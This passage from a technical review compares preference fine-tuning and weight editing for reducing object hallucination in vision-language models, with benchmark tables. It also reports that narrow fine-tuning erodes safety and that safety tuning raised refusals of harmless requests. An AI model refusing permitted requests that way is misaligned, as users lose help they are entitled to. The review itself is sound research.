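4. DPO starts from this tuned model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference. The corrected and reference answers are the preferred ones, and LLaVA's original answers are the rejected ones.

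Yang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with lists of the objects in them, and on POPE, which asks whether a given object is present. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 84.93 |
| Supervised step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 82.53 |
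| DPO without the supervised step | 22.6 | 48.0 | Not reported |
| Both steps | 11.6 | 47.9 | 82.60 |

Each step alone removed about a third of the hallucinations, and together they removed two thirds. The supervised step did this without reducing the number of real objects mentioned, so the loss of detail seems to come from DPO. An earlier method, RLAIF-V, used 16,000 examples and reached 16.2%.

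The two-step design also lets the model move further from the original LLaVA. DPO keeps the model close to a reference copy, but in OPA-DPO the supervised step has already changed that copy. On 200 heavily corrected answers, the average KL divergence between the finished model's word probabilities and the original LLaVA's was 0.371, compared with 0.039 for DPO without the supervised step.

These results do not prove that familiarity helped, because the supervised step also adds training on good answers. Nam and Jeong (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. They gave a model a list of visual cues for each picture, had it write several descriptions, and used a judge model to pick the best- and worst-grounded ones as a pair. They then varied only which model wrote the descriptions. LLaVA's average hallucination score on two benchmarks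 fell from 25.24 to 3.72 after training on its own descriptions. With descriptions by three stronger models, it fell only to between 11.22 and 16.00, although those models presumably described the pictures at least as well.

### Looking at the picture or avoiding words

Preference fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a word without making it any better at recognizing what is in an image. If the rejected answers often mention forks and the preferred ones do not, the model can lower its loss by making "fork" less likely in every description of a meal, even when the image shows a fork.

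In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of preference pairs produced by correcting a model's text. The two answers differ in only a few words, and DPO scores both with the same image, so their gradients largely cancel out and leave a weak signal for the parameters that process the image. The argument is partly heuristic, since similar answers should make the gradients cancel in the language parameters too.

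Their experiment gives it some support. They used questions about text in photographs, from a dataset that marks where each answer appears, and looked at cases where the model's attention was already concentrated on the right place. Before DPO, LLaVA-1.5 answered 66.29% of these correctly. After DPO on human-corrected pairs, it answered 65.71%, so the training had not improved its use of what it was attending to.

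P2-DPO changes the picture instead of the text, and the model writes both answers itself. It uses two kinds of pair:

- **Focus pairs.** An algorithm finds the part of the picture that receives the most attention. The model writes the preferred answer with a crop of that part added to the picture, and the rejected answer with the part blotted out.
- **Robustness pairs.** The model writes the preferred answer from the clear picture and the rejected answer from a noisy copy. During training it sees only the noisy copy and has to favour the answer based on the clear one.

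An additional loss term rewards the model when the preferred answer is much more likely given the crop than given the picture with that part blotted out. In the fork example, the crop might show the bare table beside the plate.

After this training, LLaVA answered 70.10% of the questions about text correctly. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 26.7%, compared with 34.5% for DPO on the human-corrected pairs. Another table in the paper gives 29.27% for P2-DPO, without explaining the difference. The gains were smaller on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where the rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3-billion version.

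Zhang and colleagues did not compare P2-DPO with OPA-DPO, which reached a much lower hallucination rate on AMBER (11.6%) from a similar starting point. OPA-DPO also has a term meant to make the model use the picture. This term compares the probability of a correct answer given the intact picture with its probability when 30% of the pixels are masked. Without the term, the hallucination rate rose to 15.4%, and the model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of descriptions, up from 0.6%.

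Making the term five times as strong lowered the hallucination rate further, to 9.3%. But the model then mentioned only 43.5% of the real objects, and 20.8% of its descriptions got stuck. A test should therefore also count what the model leaves out, because a lower hallucination rate is not always an improvement.

### Data, computing and lost recognition

An edit request is a single example, while the DPO methods need thousands of pairs and a way to produce them. OPA-DPO needs a stronger model to check 4,800 answers. P2-DPO needs no outside feedback, and its training used 5,446 pairs and two A100 graphics cards. However, some of its pairs are poor. When Zhang and colleagues had another language model compare the original 5,733 pairs with human answers, it flagged 510. Their filter removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the pairs used in training were still doubtful. Nam and Jeong's method uses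 an image generator to find the visual cues, has the model write eight descriptions per picture, and needs a 72-billion-parameter judge. This extra work happens only during training, and the finished model runs as before.

Khayatan and colleagues measured what else changes. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, trains on 20,000 examples, including pairs about absent objects like the one about the fork. Another language model rates how clearly the two answers in each pair differ, and pairs that merely rephrase each other count for a third as much as those with a clear contrast. They also tested OPA-DPO on the same questions. The scores, in per cent, were:

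| Test | LLaVA-1.5, untrained | LLaVA-1.5, OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5, HalluVL-DPO | Qwen2-VL, untrained | Qwen2-VL, HalluVL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a question about an absent object | 5.85 | 15.89 | 84.65 | 57.96 | 82.83 |
| Denies that a plausible absent object is present | 58.50 | 77.20 | 81.28 | 85.33 | 84.82 |
| Confirms that a present object is present | 94.85 | 85.63 | 84.30 | 93.32 | 92.03 |
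| Questions that rightly presuppose an object | 100 | 92.56 | 72.43 | 87.97 | 69.59 |

OPA-DPO sharply reduced hallucinations in LLaVA's descriptions but did little to improve its answers to questions with a false presupposition. Preference fine-tuning can thus correct one form of object hallucination and leave a closely related form mostly uncorrected, unless the preference pairs cover both.

Both methods made LLaVA miss about one in seven objects that were present, up from one in twenty. Khayatan and colleagues consider this a favourable trade-off where false claims about objects are dangerous, and they note that Qwen2-VL's recognition declined very little. But on a separate benchmark, shown in the last row of the table, HalluVL-DPO lowered both models' scores on questions about objects that were present by 18 to 28 points, replacing some false claims with false denials.

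The damage to other abilities varies greatly between methods. Nam and Jeong tested several preference-tuned versions of LLaVA on CV-Bench, a test of general visual skills. The model scored 61.9% before this tuning, 42.4% after RLAIF-V, 59.5% after OPA-DPO, and 64.4% after their own method. Evidently, DPO can be used without losing general ability.

### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

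Reinforcement fine-tuning also learns from better and worse answers, but the model generates new answers throughout training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement fine-tuning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on seven datasets, one after another, and then checked what it had retained.

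Their main reinforcement method is GRPO. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and a program gives each a reward $r_i$, which is essentially 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

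The results, in per cent, were:

| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the seven datasets | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Average loss from each dataset's best score (points) | – | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| PathVQA (medical images), one of the seven | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions in text) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |
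| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused marked catastrophic forgetting, even on text-only questions. Training on all seven datasets together did not prevent this, and the MMLU-Pro score still fell to 33.2%. GRPO caused almost no forgetting and slightly improved the general scores.

Lai and colleagues suggest that GRPO forgets less because it makes no update when all the answers to a question get the same reward, while supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given answer every time. GRPO normally also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy. Removing this penalty made training unstable but barely changed the final average on the seven datasets (59.5% against 60.0%).

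The comparison was not entirely even, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high, which could account for some of the forgetting. GRPO also learned much less from PathVQA, the dataset furthest from what the model already knew. Not every reinforcement method preserved general knowledge: ReMax lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 35.4%. Lai and colleagues did not test DPO, so these results do not show whether it forgets more like supervised fine-tuning or more like GRPO.

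The feature that may protect old knowledge also limits what GRPO can correct. If a model never calls a nadaswaram by its name, all eight answers are wrong and training has nothing to reinforce. *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Every answer was wrong in 12% of groups for the questions on which a model's answers agreed most, and in 63% for those on which they varied most. In the same paper's tests, GRPO improved scores on POPE and another hallucination benchmark but slightly worsened them on one that uses video. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a completely unfamiliar name because someone supplies the answer, which may also explain its advantage on PathVQA.

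### Safety after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. Another model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, and they counted only the most harmful of three answers to each question. The average rose from 1.37 to 70.71.

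On questions without pictures, the average was only 41.19. When the LoRA matrices were much smaller (rank 8 instead of 128), the score was 39.12 with pictures but 1.19 without, so a text-only safety check would have missed nearly all of the damage. Another round of fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced the harmful behaviour but did not remove it.

This experiment used racist training data, which nobody would use to correct hallucinations, so it does not show that DPO on pictures of meals would make a model unsafe. But harmless data can also weaken safety, at least in text-only models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made two models substantially less safe, though less so than harmful data did. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, suggests an explanation.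 Harmful and harmless requests still produce distinguishable internal vectors in these models, but the models refuse the harmful requests less often.

Training a model to refuse more can overshoot, much as training it to deny absent objects can. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of harmful image questions that a model refused from 78.0% to 92.9% on one dataset, but it also raised refusals on a separate set of harmless requests from 15.3% to 24.7%. Hallucination benchmarks would not detect either kind of change, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to correct its descriptions should also test its refusals, with pictures as well as text.

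## Can a weight edit do the work of preference fine-tuning?

A weight edit can reduce object hallucination without training. On LLaVA-1.5, an edit called Nullu cut the share of captions that mention an absent object from 20.4% to 15.2%. Its developers argue that it works towards the same goal as DPO, but their argument covers only the first training step of a very simplified model.

### How Nullu changes the weights

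Editors such as ROME change what a model returns for one fact. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, instead look for directions in the model's internal vectors that separate false descriptions from true ones in general, and remove them:

1. They take pairs of descriptions of the same picture from an existing dataset, LURE. One is accurate. GPT-3.5 wrote the other by swapping in objects that a model is likely to hallucinate, such as those that often appear alongside the real ones.
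2. The model reads each description together with the picture. At each layer, they average the vectors over all tokens, which leaves one vector per description.
3. They subtract the truthful vector in each pair from the hallucinated one and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix, $E = X_h - X_t$.
4. Singular value decomposition, $E = U\Sigma V^\top$, gives a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $V$, ordered by how much of the differences each one accounts for. They keep the first $k$ columns, $V_k$, and call the space these span the HalluSpace.
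5. They project the MLP's weights away from these directions:

$$W_{edited} = (I - V_k V_k^\top)\,W$$

For LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues remove four directions in each of layers 16 to 32. The edited weight matrices replace the originals, so the model runs as fast as before.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the only direction to remove is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection is then

$$I - vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

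| Feature before the edit | Amount along $v$ | Feature after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The projection removes true information along with false. If the model represents a fork that really is in the picture partly along $v$, the edit removes that part too. The edit also applies to every input, because Nullu has no gate that limits it to certain pictures. But it changes only what the MLPs add. Attention and the unedited early layers can still supply information along $v$, so the edit weakens these directions without eliminating them.

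### Fewer false objects

Yang and colleagues tested Nullu on 500 photographs with captions of at most 64 tokens. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 32.4% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.6% in mPLUG-Owl2. For LLaVA-1.5, a small part of the drop came from Nullu's use of beam search, which keeps several candidate captions while writing. Beam search without any edit lowered the rate from 20.4% to 19.5%.

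The result for LLaVA-1.5 depends heavily on how many directions the edit removes:

| Directions removed at each layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | 20.2 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 17.2 |

Removing two directions had almost no effect, and removing more than four made the result worse. Yang and colleagues have no theory that predicts the best number, so they tried several, apparently on the same benchmark they report, so the 15.2% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

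The edit did not reduce general ability in these tests. LLaVA's score on the perception tasks of MME, a broad benchmark, rose from 1,246 to 1,331. More than half of the gain came from reading text in pictures, which has no obvious connection to hallucinated objects. GPT-4V also rated the edited model's answers as more accurate (6.53 out of 10, up from 5.89) and more detailed (5.59, up from 5.02), though this test used only 24 images.

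The edited LLaVA was slightly worse at recognising objects that were present, confirming 87.1% of them on POPE, down from 89.4%. MiniGPT-4's rate fell much further, from 97.1% to 78.5%, but the unedited model had answered yes to almost every question, and editing raised its overall accuracy on randomly chosen objects from 64.3% to 77.2%. In free descriptions, the edited LLaVA mentioned 63.6% of the real objects that the test looked for, compared with 64.1% before editing, so Nullu did not lower the hallucination rate simply by making the model name fewer things.

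### What else lies along the removed directions

Yang and colleagues translated the removed directions into the words they most resemble. Few of these words name objects, and most are words such as "background", "nearby", "left", "another" and "position". LLaVA also uses many of them when its input image is badly distorted, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the HalluSpace reflects the language backbone's expectations about what a scene usually contains. The words also fit a simpler explanation. The edit may discourage sentences that add another chair to the left or a person in the background, which are often, but not always, wrong.

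To further support their claim that the HalluSpace represents hallucination, Yang and colleagues compared the model's vectors before and after the edit on 100 images where Nullu had worked. The change's component in the HalluSpace was about ten times as large as a random vector's. The test is nearly circular, because the edit removes whatever lies in the HalluSpace.

Several later papers report that the edit removes too much. In an example from *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA describes a bedroom and adds a chair that is not there. Nullu removes the chair from the description but also drops the real bed. The paper's own editor, also called HIME, weakens the projection at layers where the model's attention already distinguishes clearly between true and false descriptions.

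Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, found that edits of this kind made descriptions more repetitive and less coherent. They argue that subtracting one description's vector from another's leaves a mixture of hallucination and ordinary meaning. Their method first removes everything that resembles the truthful descriptions, then edits only the weights most closely aligned with what remains. The finding about repetition is hard to reconcile with the tests by Yang and colleagues, in which a standard measure of caption quality barely changed (15.72 before the edit, 15.69 after).

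Another objection is that one set of directions cannot suit every picture. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) sort the differences into clusters and find separate directions for each. For each new picture, they decide how much weight to give each cluster by comparing the model's vectors with and without part of the image masked. This requires extra computation for every input, and avoiding that is one of Nullu's main attractions.

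Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, ran Nullu again and found a smaller benefit. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 24.3% to 20.5%, and beam search alone brought it down to 22.6%. The benefit was also small on newer models:

| Captions with a hallucination (%) | Qwen3-VL (4B) | Qwen3-VL (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
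| Unedited | 39.2 | 36.4 | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Nullu | 37.8 | 34.8 | 30.5 | 32.6 |
| DARE | 36.8 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Lee and colleagues' explanation involves teacher forcing. Nullu finds its directions while the model processes prepared descriptions, but hallucinations occur while it generates its own. In captions where LLaVA had hallucinated an object, they compared the scores of the false word and the correct one. In most cases Nullu hardly changed the gap, so the false word still scored higher. The edit also reduced attention to the visual tokens by 7.5% on average in layers 16 to 31, which is unwelcome in a method meant to make descriptions more faithful to the picture.

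DARE, their alternative, adds directions from the model's own writing by recording how the internal vector changes over the last few tokens before a hallucinated object appears. It also compares pairs of photographs that are identical except that one object has been erased. On LLaVA-1.5, directions from the model's own writing alone lowered the hallucination rate to 17.6%, compared with 20.5% for directions from prepared text. All three sources together lowered it to 14.9%. Nam and Jeong found a similar pattern in their DPO experiments, where LLaVA learned more from its own descriptions than from those of stronger models.

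### The claimed link to DPO

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) first connected this kind of projection with preference fine-tuning in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. Their editor, ProFS, reduces toxic language in text-only models. It works almost exactly like Nullu, but uses pairs of toxic and harmless texts instead of the descriptions. They describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step, and Yang and colleagues adapted the argument to hallucination.

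The derivation replaces the language model with a much simpler one. A single matrix $W$ transforms the feature vector $x$, and the probability of the next word $y$ depends on how well the result matches that word's vector $o_y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(o_y^\top W x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $x_t$ and $o_t$ be the feature and the next word's vector for the truthful text, and $x_h$ and $o_h$ those for the hallucinated text. Before training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so every pair has the same influence on the DPO loss. If the terms that come from $Z$ cancel, the first update is proportional to the average over all pairs of

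$$o_t x_t^\top - o_h x_h^\top = -\,o_h (x_h - x_t)^\top + (o_t - o_h)\,x_t^\top$$

(Both papers print the opposite sign, because they write the loss as if the toxic or hallucinated answer were the preferred one.)

The first term on the right contains $x_h - x_t$, the same difference that forms a row of Nullu's matrix $E$, so DPO and Nullu would both act against the feature difference. Uppaal and colleagues add a statistical argument, which assumes that a toxic text's vector is the sum of an average vector, a toxic part, a context part, and noise, and that the vector of its harmless partner lacks only the toxic part. DPO's update then mixes the toxic part with the others, and the toxic part stands out only after averaging over many examples. Singular value decomposition extracts it directly, which is why they call the edit denoised.

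The derivation has several weak points, starting with its assumption about $Z$. The contribution of $Z$ for an input $x$ is $\bar{o}(x)\,x^\top$, where $\bar{o}(x)$ is the average word vector weighted by the model's probabilities. The contributions from the truthful and hallucinated inputs are certain to cancel only if the two inputs are the same. But then $x_h - x_t$ is zero, and the term that is supposed to link DPO to the edit vanishes. The two answers in a DPO pair follow the same picture and question, so their features are identical at the first word and differ only after the answers diverge.

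The second term, $(o_t - o_h)\,x_t^\top$, has no counterpart in the edit. It makes the truthful word more likely than the hallucinated one in a given context. In the pasta example, this is the part of the update that can teach the model to say there is no fork when the image shows a bare table. Uppaal and colleagues treat such context as something to filter out. That is reasonable for a word that is undesirable everywhere, but "fork" is undesirable only when the image contains no fork.

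The projection is also on the wrong side of the matrix. In this simple model, the feature differences belong to the input of $W$, so removing them there would give $W(I - V_kV_k^\top)$. *VCE* (2026), a later method of the same kind, uses this form. ProFS and Nullu use $(I - V_kV_k^\top)W$, which removes directions from the output and generally gives a different matrix.

Even if all of this were repaired, the result would apply only to the first step of DPO training. After that, the model no longer matches its frozen copy, pairs with a large margin have less influence, and each update depends on earlier ones. DPO also changes a model gradually, while the projection removes a direction entirely in one edit. The derivation therefore doesn't show that a fully trained DPO model would resemble an edited one.

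An experiment with a real network gives the link somewhat better support. Uppaal and colleagues calculated the first DPO update for GPT-2 medium, a text-only model with 355 million parameters, and measured how much of it lay in the toxic directions that ProFS removes. The share was well above that for a random matrix, especially in the later layers, and it grew with more examples. But this comparison is a weak test, because two directions out of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 would account for only about 4% of a random matrix's size.

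### ProFS and DPO compared on text

Uppaal and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, in text-only models. They prompted GPT-2 medium with text that tends to provoke toxic replies and had a classifier score the results. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Method | Pairs used | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.0 | 29.7 |
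| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 500 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

ProFS used a quarter as much data as DPO and reduced toxicity almost twice as much, though it made the model's output slightly less fluent. It had a clear effect even with 50 preference pairs.

Nullu leaves out centring, a step in which ProFS removes the direction of the average harmless text from the differences before decomposing them. ProFS does this because that direction mostly represents punctuation and common words. Without centring, the edit also removed that direction, and GPT-2 produced nonsense. Nullu's caption scores show no such collapse, so centring may matter less in its setting.

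ProFS was almost unaffected by wrong labels, even when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and harmless texts in half of the pairs. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference, for example from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −0.8). Both vectors lie along the same line, so the decomposition finds the same direction. DPO, however, trains the model towards the toxic answer when a pair is swapped.

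This robustness also shows that the edit uses little of the information in a preference. ProFS removes whatever distinguishes the two kinds of text, regardless of which is better, so it would make almost the same edit if every label were wrong. This works for toxicity because the main directions correspond to swear words and insults, which the model can usually do without. With hallucination, one direction might help the model represent both a real bed and an imagined chair, so removing it could affect both.

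ProFS also did well on broader preferences. Uppaal and colleagues applied both methods to Mistral-7B with 500 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Another model picked the ProFS answers over the original model's 78.2% of the time, and the DPO answers over the original's 74.1% of the time. But the full dataset has 42,500 examples, and DPO might gain more than ProFS from all of them.

### A preference-trained baseline, and an editor that uses DPO

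Yang and colleagues compared Nullu with methods that change how the model picks its words or that revise the finished caption. Neither their main results nor their supplement includes a model trained with DPO, so their experiments do not test whether the edit can replace DPO training.

Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, include one such model. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with captions of up to 64 tokens, in per cent:

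| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 6.2 |
| Nullu | 17.0 | 5.9 |
| HIRE | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| M3ID with DPO | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| HIRE and Nullu together | 13.2 | 4.6 |

DPO did better than Nullu on both measures, though only slightly on the second. This is weak evidence, because Suo and colleagues took some of the other methods' results from earlier papers, and the DPO entry combines preference training with M3ID, a method designed to strengthen the picture's influence.

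HIRE is their own editor, and it uses DPO for part of its training. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the internal vectors while the model writes. One of its two parts, the Editor, learns from 2,000 images, each paired with a noisy copy. The text stays the same, so the difference between the two sets of vectors should reflect the loss of visual information. One encoder learns to represent the meaning of each token, another learns to represent signs of hallucination, and a decoder combines them into a direction $\Delta$ that is specific to that token. The edit is

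$$h' = h + \alpha\Delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative value makes the model hallucinate more, which Suo and colleagues suggest could be useful in creative writing.

The other part, the Router, is a small network that decides which tokens to edit, and it is trained with DPO. For each training image, LLaVA writes several captions with different choices of tokens to edit. The caption with the smallest share of hallucinated objects becomes the preferred example, and the one with the largest share the rejected example. DPO then makes the Router more likely to repeat the choices behind the preferred caption. Suo and colleagues omit DPO's frozen reference copy because the Router starts from scratch and has no earlier behaviour to preserve.

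For captions of up to 512 tokens, HIRE reduced the share that contained a hallucination from 51.3% to 30.2%. The Editor alone, applied to every token, reached 30.4%, so almost none of the reduction came from DPO. The Router instead saved computation, cutting the overhead relative to the unedited model from 59% to about 15%.

HIRE also reduced hallucinations with little or no loss of detail. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.0% to 20.4%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 44.5% to 49.9%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA mentioned slightly fewer real objects after the edit (49.0%, down from 51.2%). On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the hallucination rate fell from 46.6% to 36.8% with no loss of real objects. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

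## Which does better when both are tested side by side?

When a vision-language model needs thousands of corrections, fine-tuning teaches it more of them than current editors do, but often severely weakens its other abilities. *MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and editing on the same 25,792 facts, with more than 49,000 images, in two models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

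### Updating old facts and adding new ones

About 13,500 of the facts are updates. To make these, Fu and colleagues took encyclopedic questions that both models answered correctly, many about plants, birds and buildings, and had GPT-4o invent a different answer of the same type. One update changes an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany. The other 12,300 or so are real facts that were new to the models, about people, films, products and events that entered Wikipedia between February and November 2025.

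Each fact has one picture and question for training, and a different picture and a reworded question for testing. The scores therefore measure generality rather than reliability. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right words anywhere.

The three preference methods, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, are relatives of DPO. The preferred answer in each pair was the right one, and the rejected answer was the outdated one or another mistake. These are the results for InternVL2.5, in per cent:

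| Method | Updated facts: new answer | Updated facts: outdated answer | Unknown facts: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 5.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (all parameters) | 35.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| LoRA | 29.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| CPO | 33.4 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| ORPO | 35.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| SimPO | 33.2 | 3.9 | 17.4 |
| WISE | 6.1 | 39.5 | 6.5 |
| GRACE | 0.6 | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| Correct text in the prompt | 67.0 | 6.5 | 76.0 |

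Results for Qwen2.5-VL were similar. It gave 38.4% of the updated answers after full fine-tuning, 5.9% with WISE and 0.7% with GRACE. Preference fine-tuning suppressed outdated answers slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't teach the models more new answers.

After full fine-tuning, at least 59% of InternVL's answers were neither the old answer nor the new one, so training displaced the old fact more often than it taught the new one. In the habitat example, several methods led the model to answer "South America".

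GRACE's score is unsurprising, because its corrections rarely carried over to a new photograph even after a single edit. But it also lowered the score on unknown facts from 5.0% to 0.3%, so it must have changed answers it should have left alone. WISE's result differs more from the tests by Nikandrou and colleagues, in which its single corrections carried over to as many as 96% of new examples. The obvious difference is the number of edits, and Fu and colleagues note that editing methods can usually handle no more than about 3,000 in a row.

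### The damage to other abilities

Fu and colleagues then gave the trained models 11 general tests. The table shows InternVL2.5's results on four of them. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in pictures.

| Method | Trained on | MME | OCRBench | MMMU | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,688 | 88.7 | 53.6 | 89.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | Updated facts | 499 | 64.4 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | Unknown facts | 1,091 | 69.1 | 52.1 | 82.9 |
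| LoRA | Updated facts | 985 | 80.3 | 45.3 | 56.5 |
| SimPO | Updated facts | 469 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 39.9 |
| WISE | Updated facts | 1,673 | 88.4 | 53.4 | 88.3 |

Part of this damage probably comes from models losing the ability to answer in the requested form. Scores fell much further on MME and POPE, which ask yes-or-no questions, than on MMMU. On a multiple-choice test with four options, Qwen2.5-VL scored 69.5% before training and 17.7% after ORPO, below the 25% expected from guessing. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* gives an example from MME, where a question asks whether a picture shows C++ code and requests a single word or phrase. The original LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes". After fine-tuning on news, it wrote a short report about a "Hello, World!" program running on a computer from the 1950s.

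LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in most of these tests, but not all. On MMBench, another broad test, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 82.2% to 30.3% after full fine-tuning and to 9.1% after LoRA.

Training on updated facts did far more harm than training on unknown ones, although the two sets are about the same size. Fu and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the new facts and what the model had already learned. But the updates are also false, and training on 13,500 wrong statements about birds and churches may teach a model to give wrong answers in general. Real updates, such as a footballer's new club, contradict much less of what a model has learned, so they might do less damage.

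### Reading the comparison with care

WISE preserved the models' abilities almost perfectly, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its small, targeted updates. But the models also learned almost nothing from it, and InternVL scored 6.5% on unknown facts with WISE, compared with 5.0% without any training. A method that changed nothing would also have preserved every ability, so the experiment cannot show how much WISE would preserve if its corrections had worked.

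The results for preference fine-tuning don't carry over to DPO as developers usually apply it. CPO drops DPO's frozen copy, so the part of its loss that compares the two answers is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)\right]\right)$$

This expression doesn't depend on where the model started. ORPO and SimPO compare the answers differently, but they don't use a frozen copy either. Fu and colleagues also trained all the parameters with each of these methods. OPA-DPO, which did use a frozen copy, lowered LLaVA's POPE accuracy by only about two points, though its task was different and it used less data.

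It is also hard to interpret why updated answers scored about twice as high as unknown ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that updates can build on information the model already has about a familiar object. But the two sets cover different subjects, and many of the unknown facts are exact dates, which are hard to reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, where the outdated answer was one of the options, the models did better on unknown facts.

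### From pictures to text and back

Fu and colleagues also tested whether corrections carry over between pictures and text. For the text versions, they replaced phrases such as "this flower" with the object's name and removed the picture. The results for InternVL2.5, in per cent, were:

| Training → test | Full fine-tuning, updated | Full fine-tuning, unknown | ORPO, updated | WISE, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
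| Pictures → pictures | 35.2 | 17.4 | 35.2 | 6.1 |
| Pictures → text | 19.8 | 13.7 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Text → pictures | 27.6 | 11.7 | 24.1 | 5.7 |

After full fine-tuning with pictures, the model gave the new answer to 19.8% of text questions about updated facts and the old answer to 6.0%. It gave neither answer to the rest, which suggests that the training affected the model's textual knowledge mostly by disrupting it.

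For updated facts, training on text and testing with pictures worked better than the reverse. The model could already recognise these objects, so it could apply a new fact learned about a name when shown a picture. For unknown people and products, InternVL had no link between name and picture, and training on text and testing with pictures did worst. Qwen2.5-VL did not show this pattern for unknown facts. It correctly answered 14.7% of picture questions after training on text, and 13.6% of text questions after training on pictures.

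### Did editing papers test fine-tuning fairly?

Editing papers have usually reported fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but much of that weakness comes from how they trained the model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, examined the code behind such baselines for text-only models. These baselines usually train on one correction until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole set of corrections several times, in a new order each time, and averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update.

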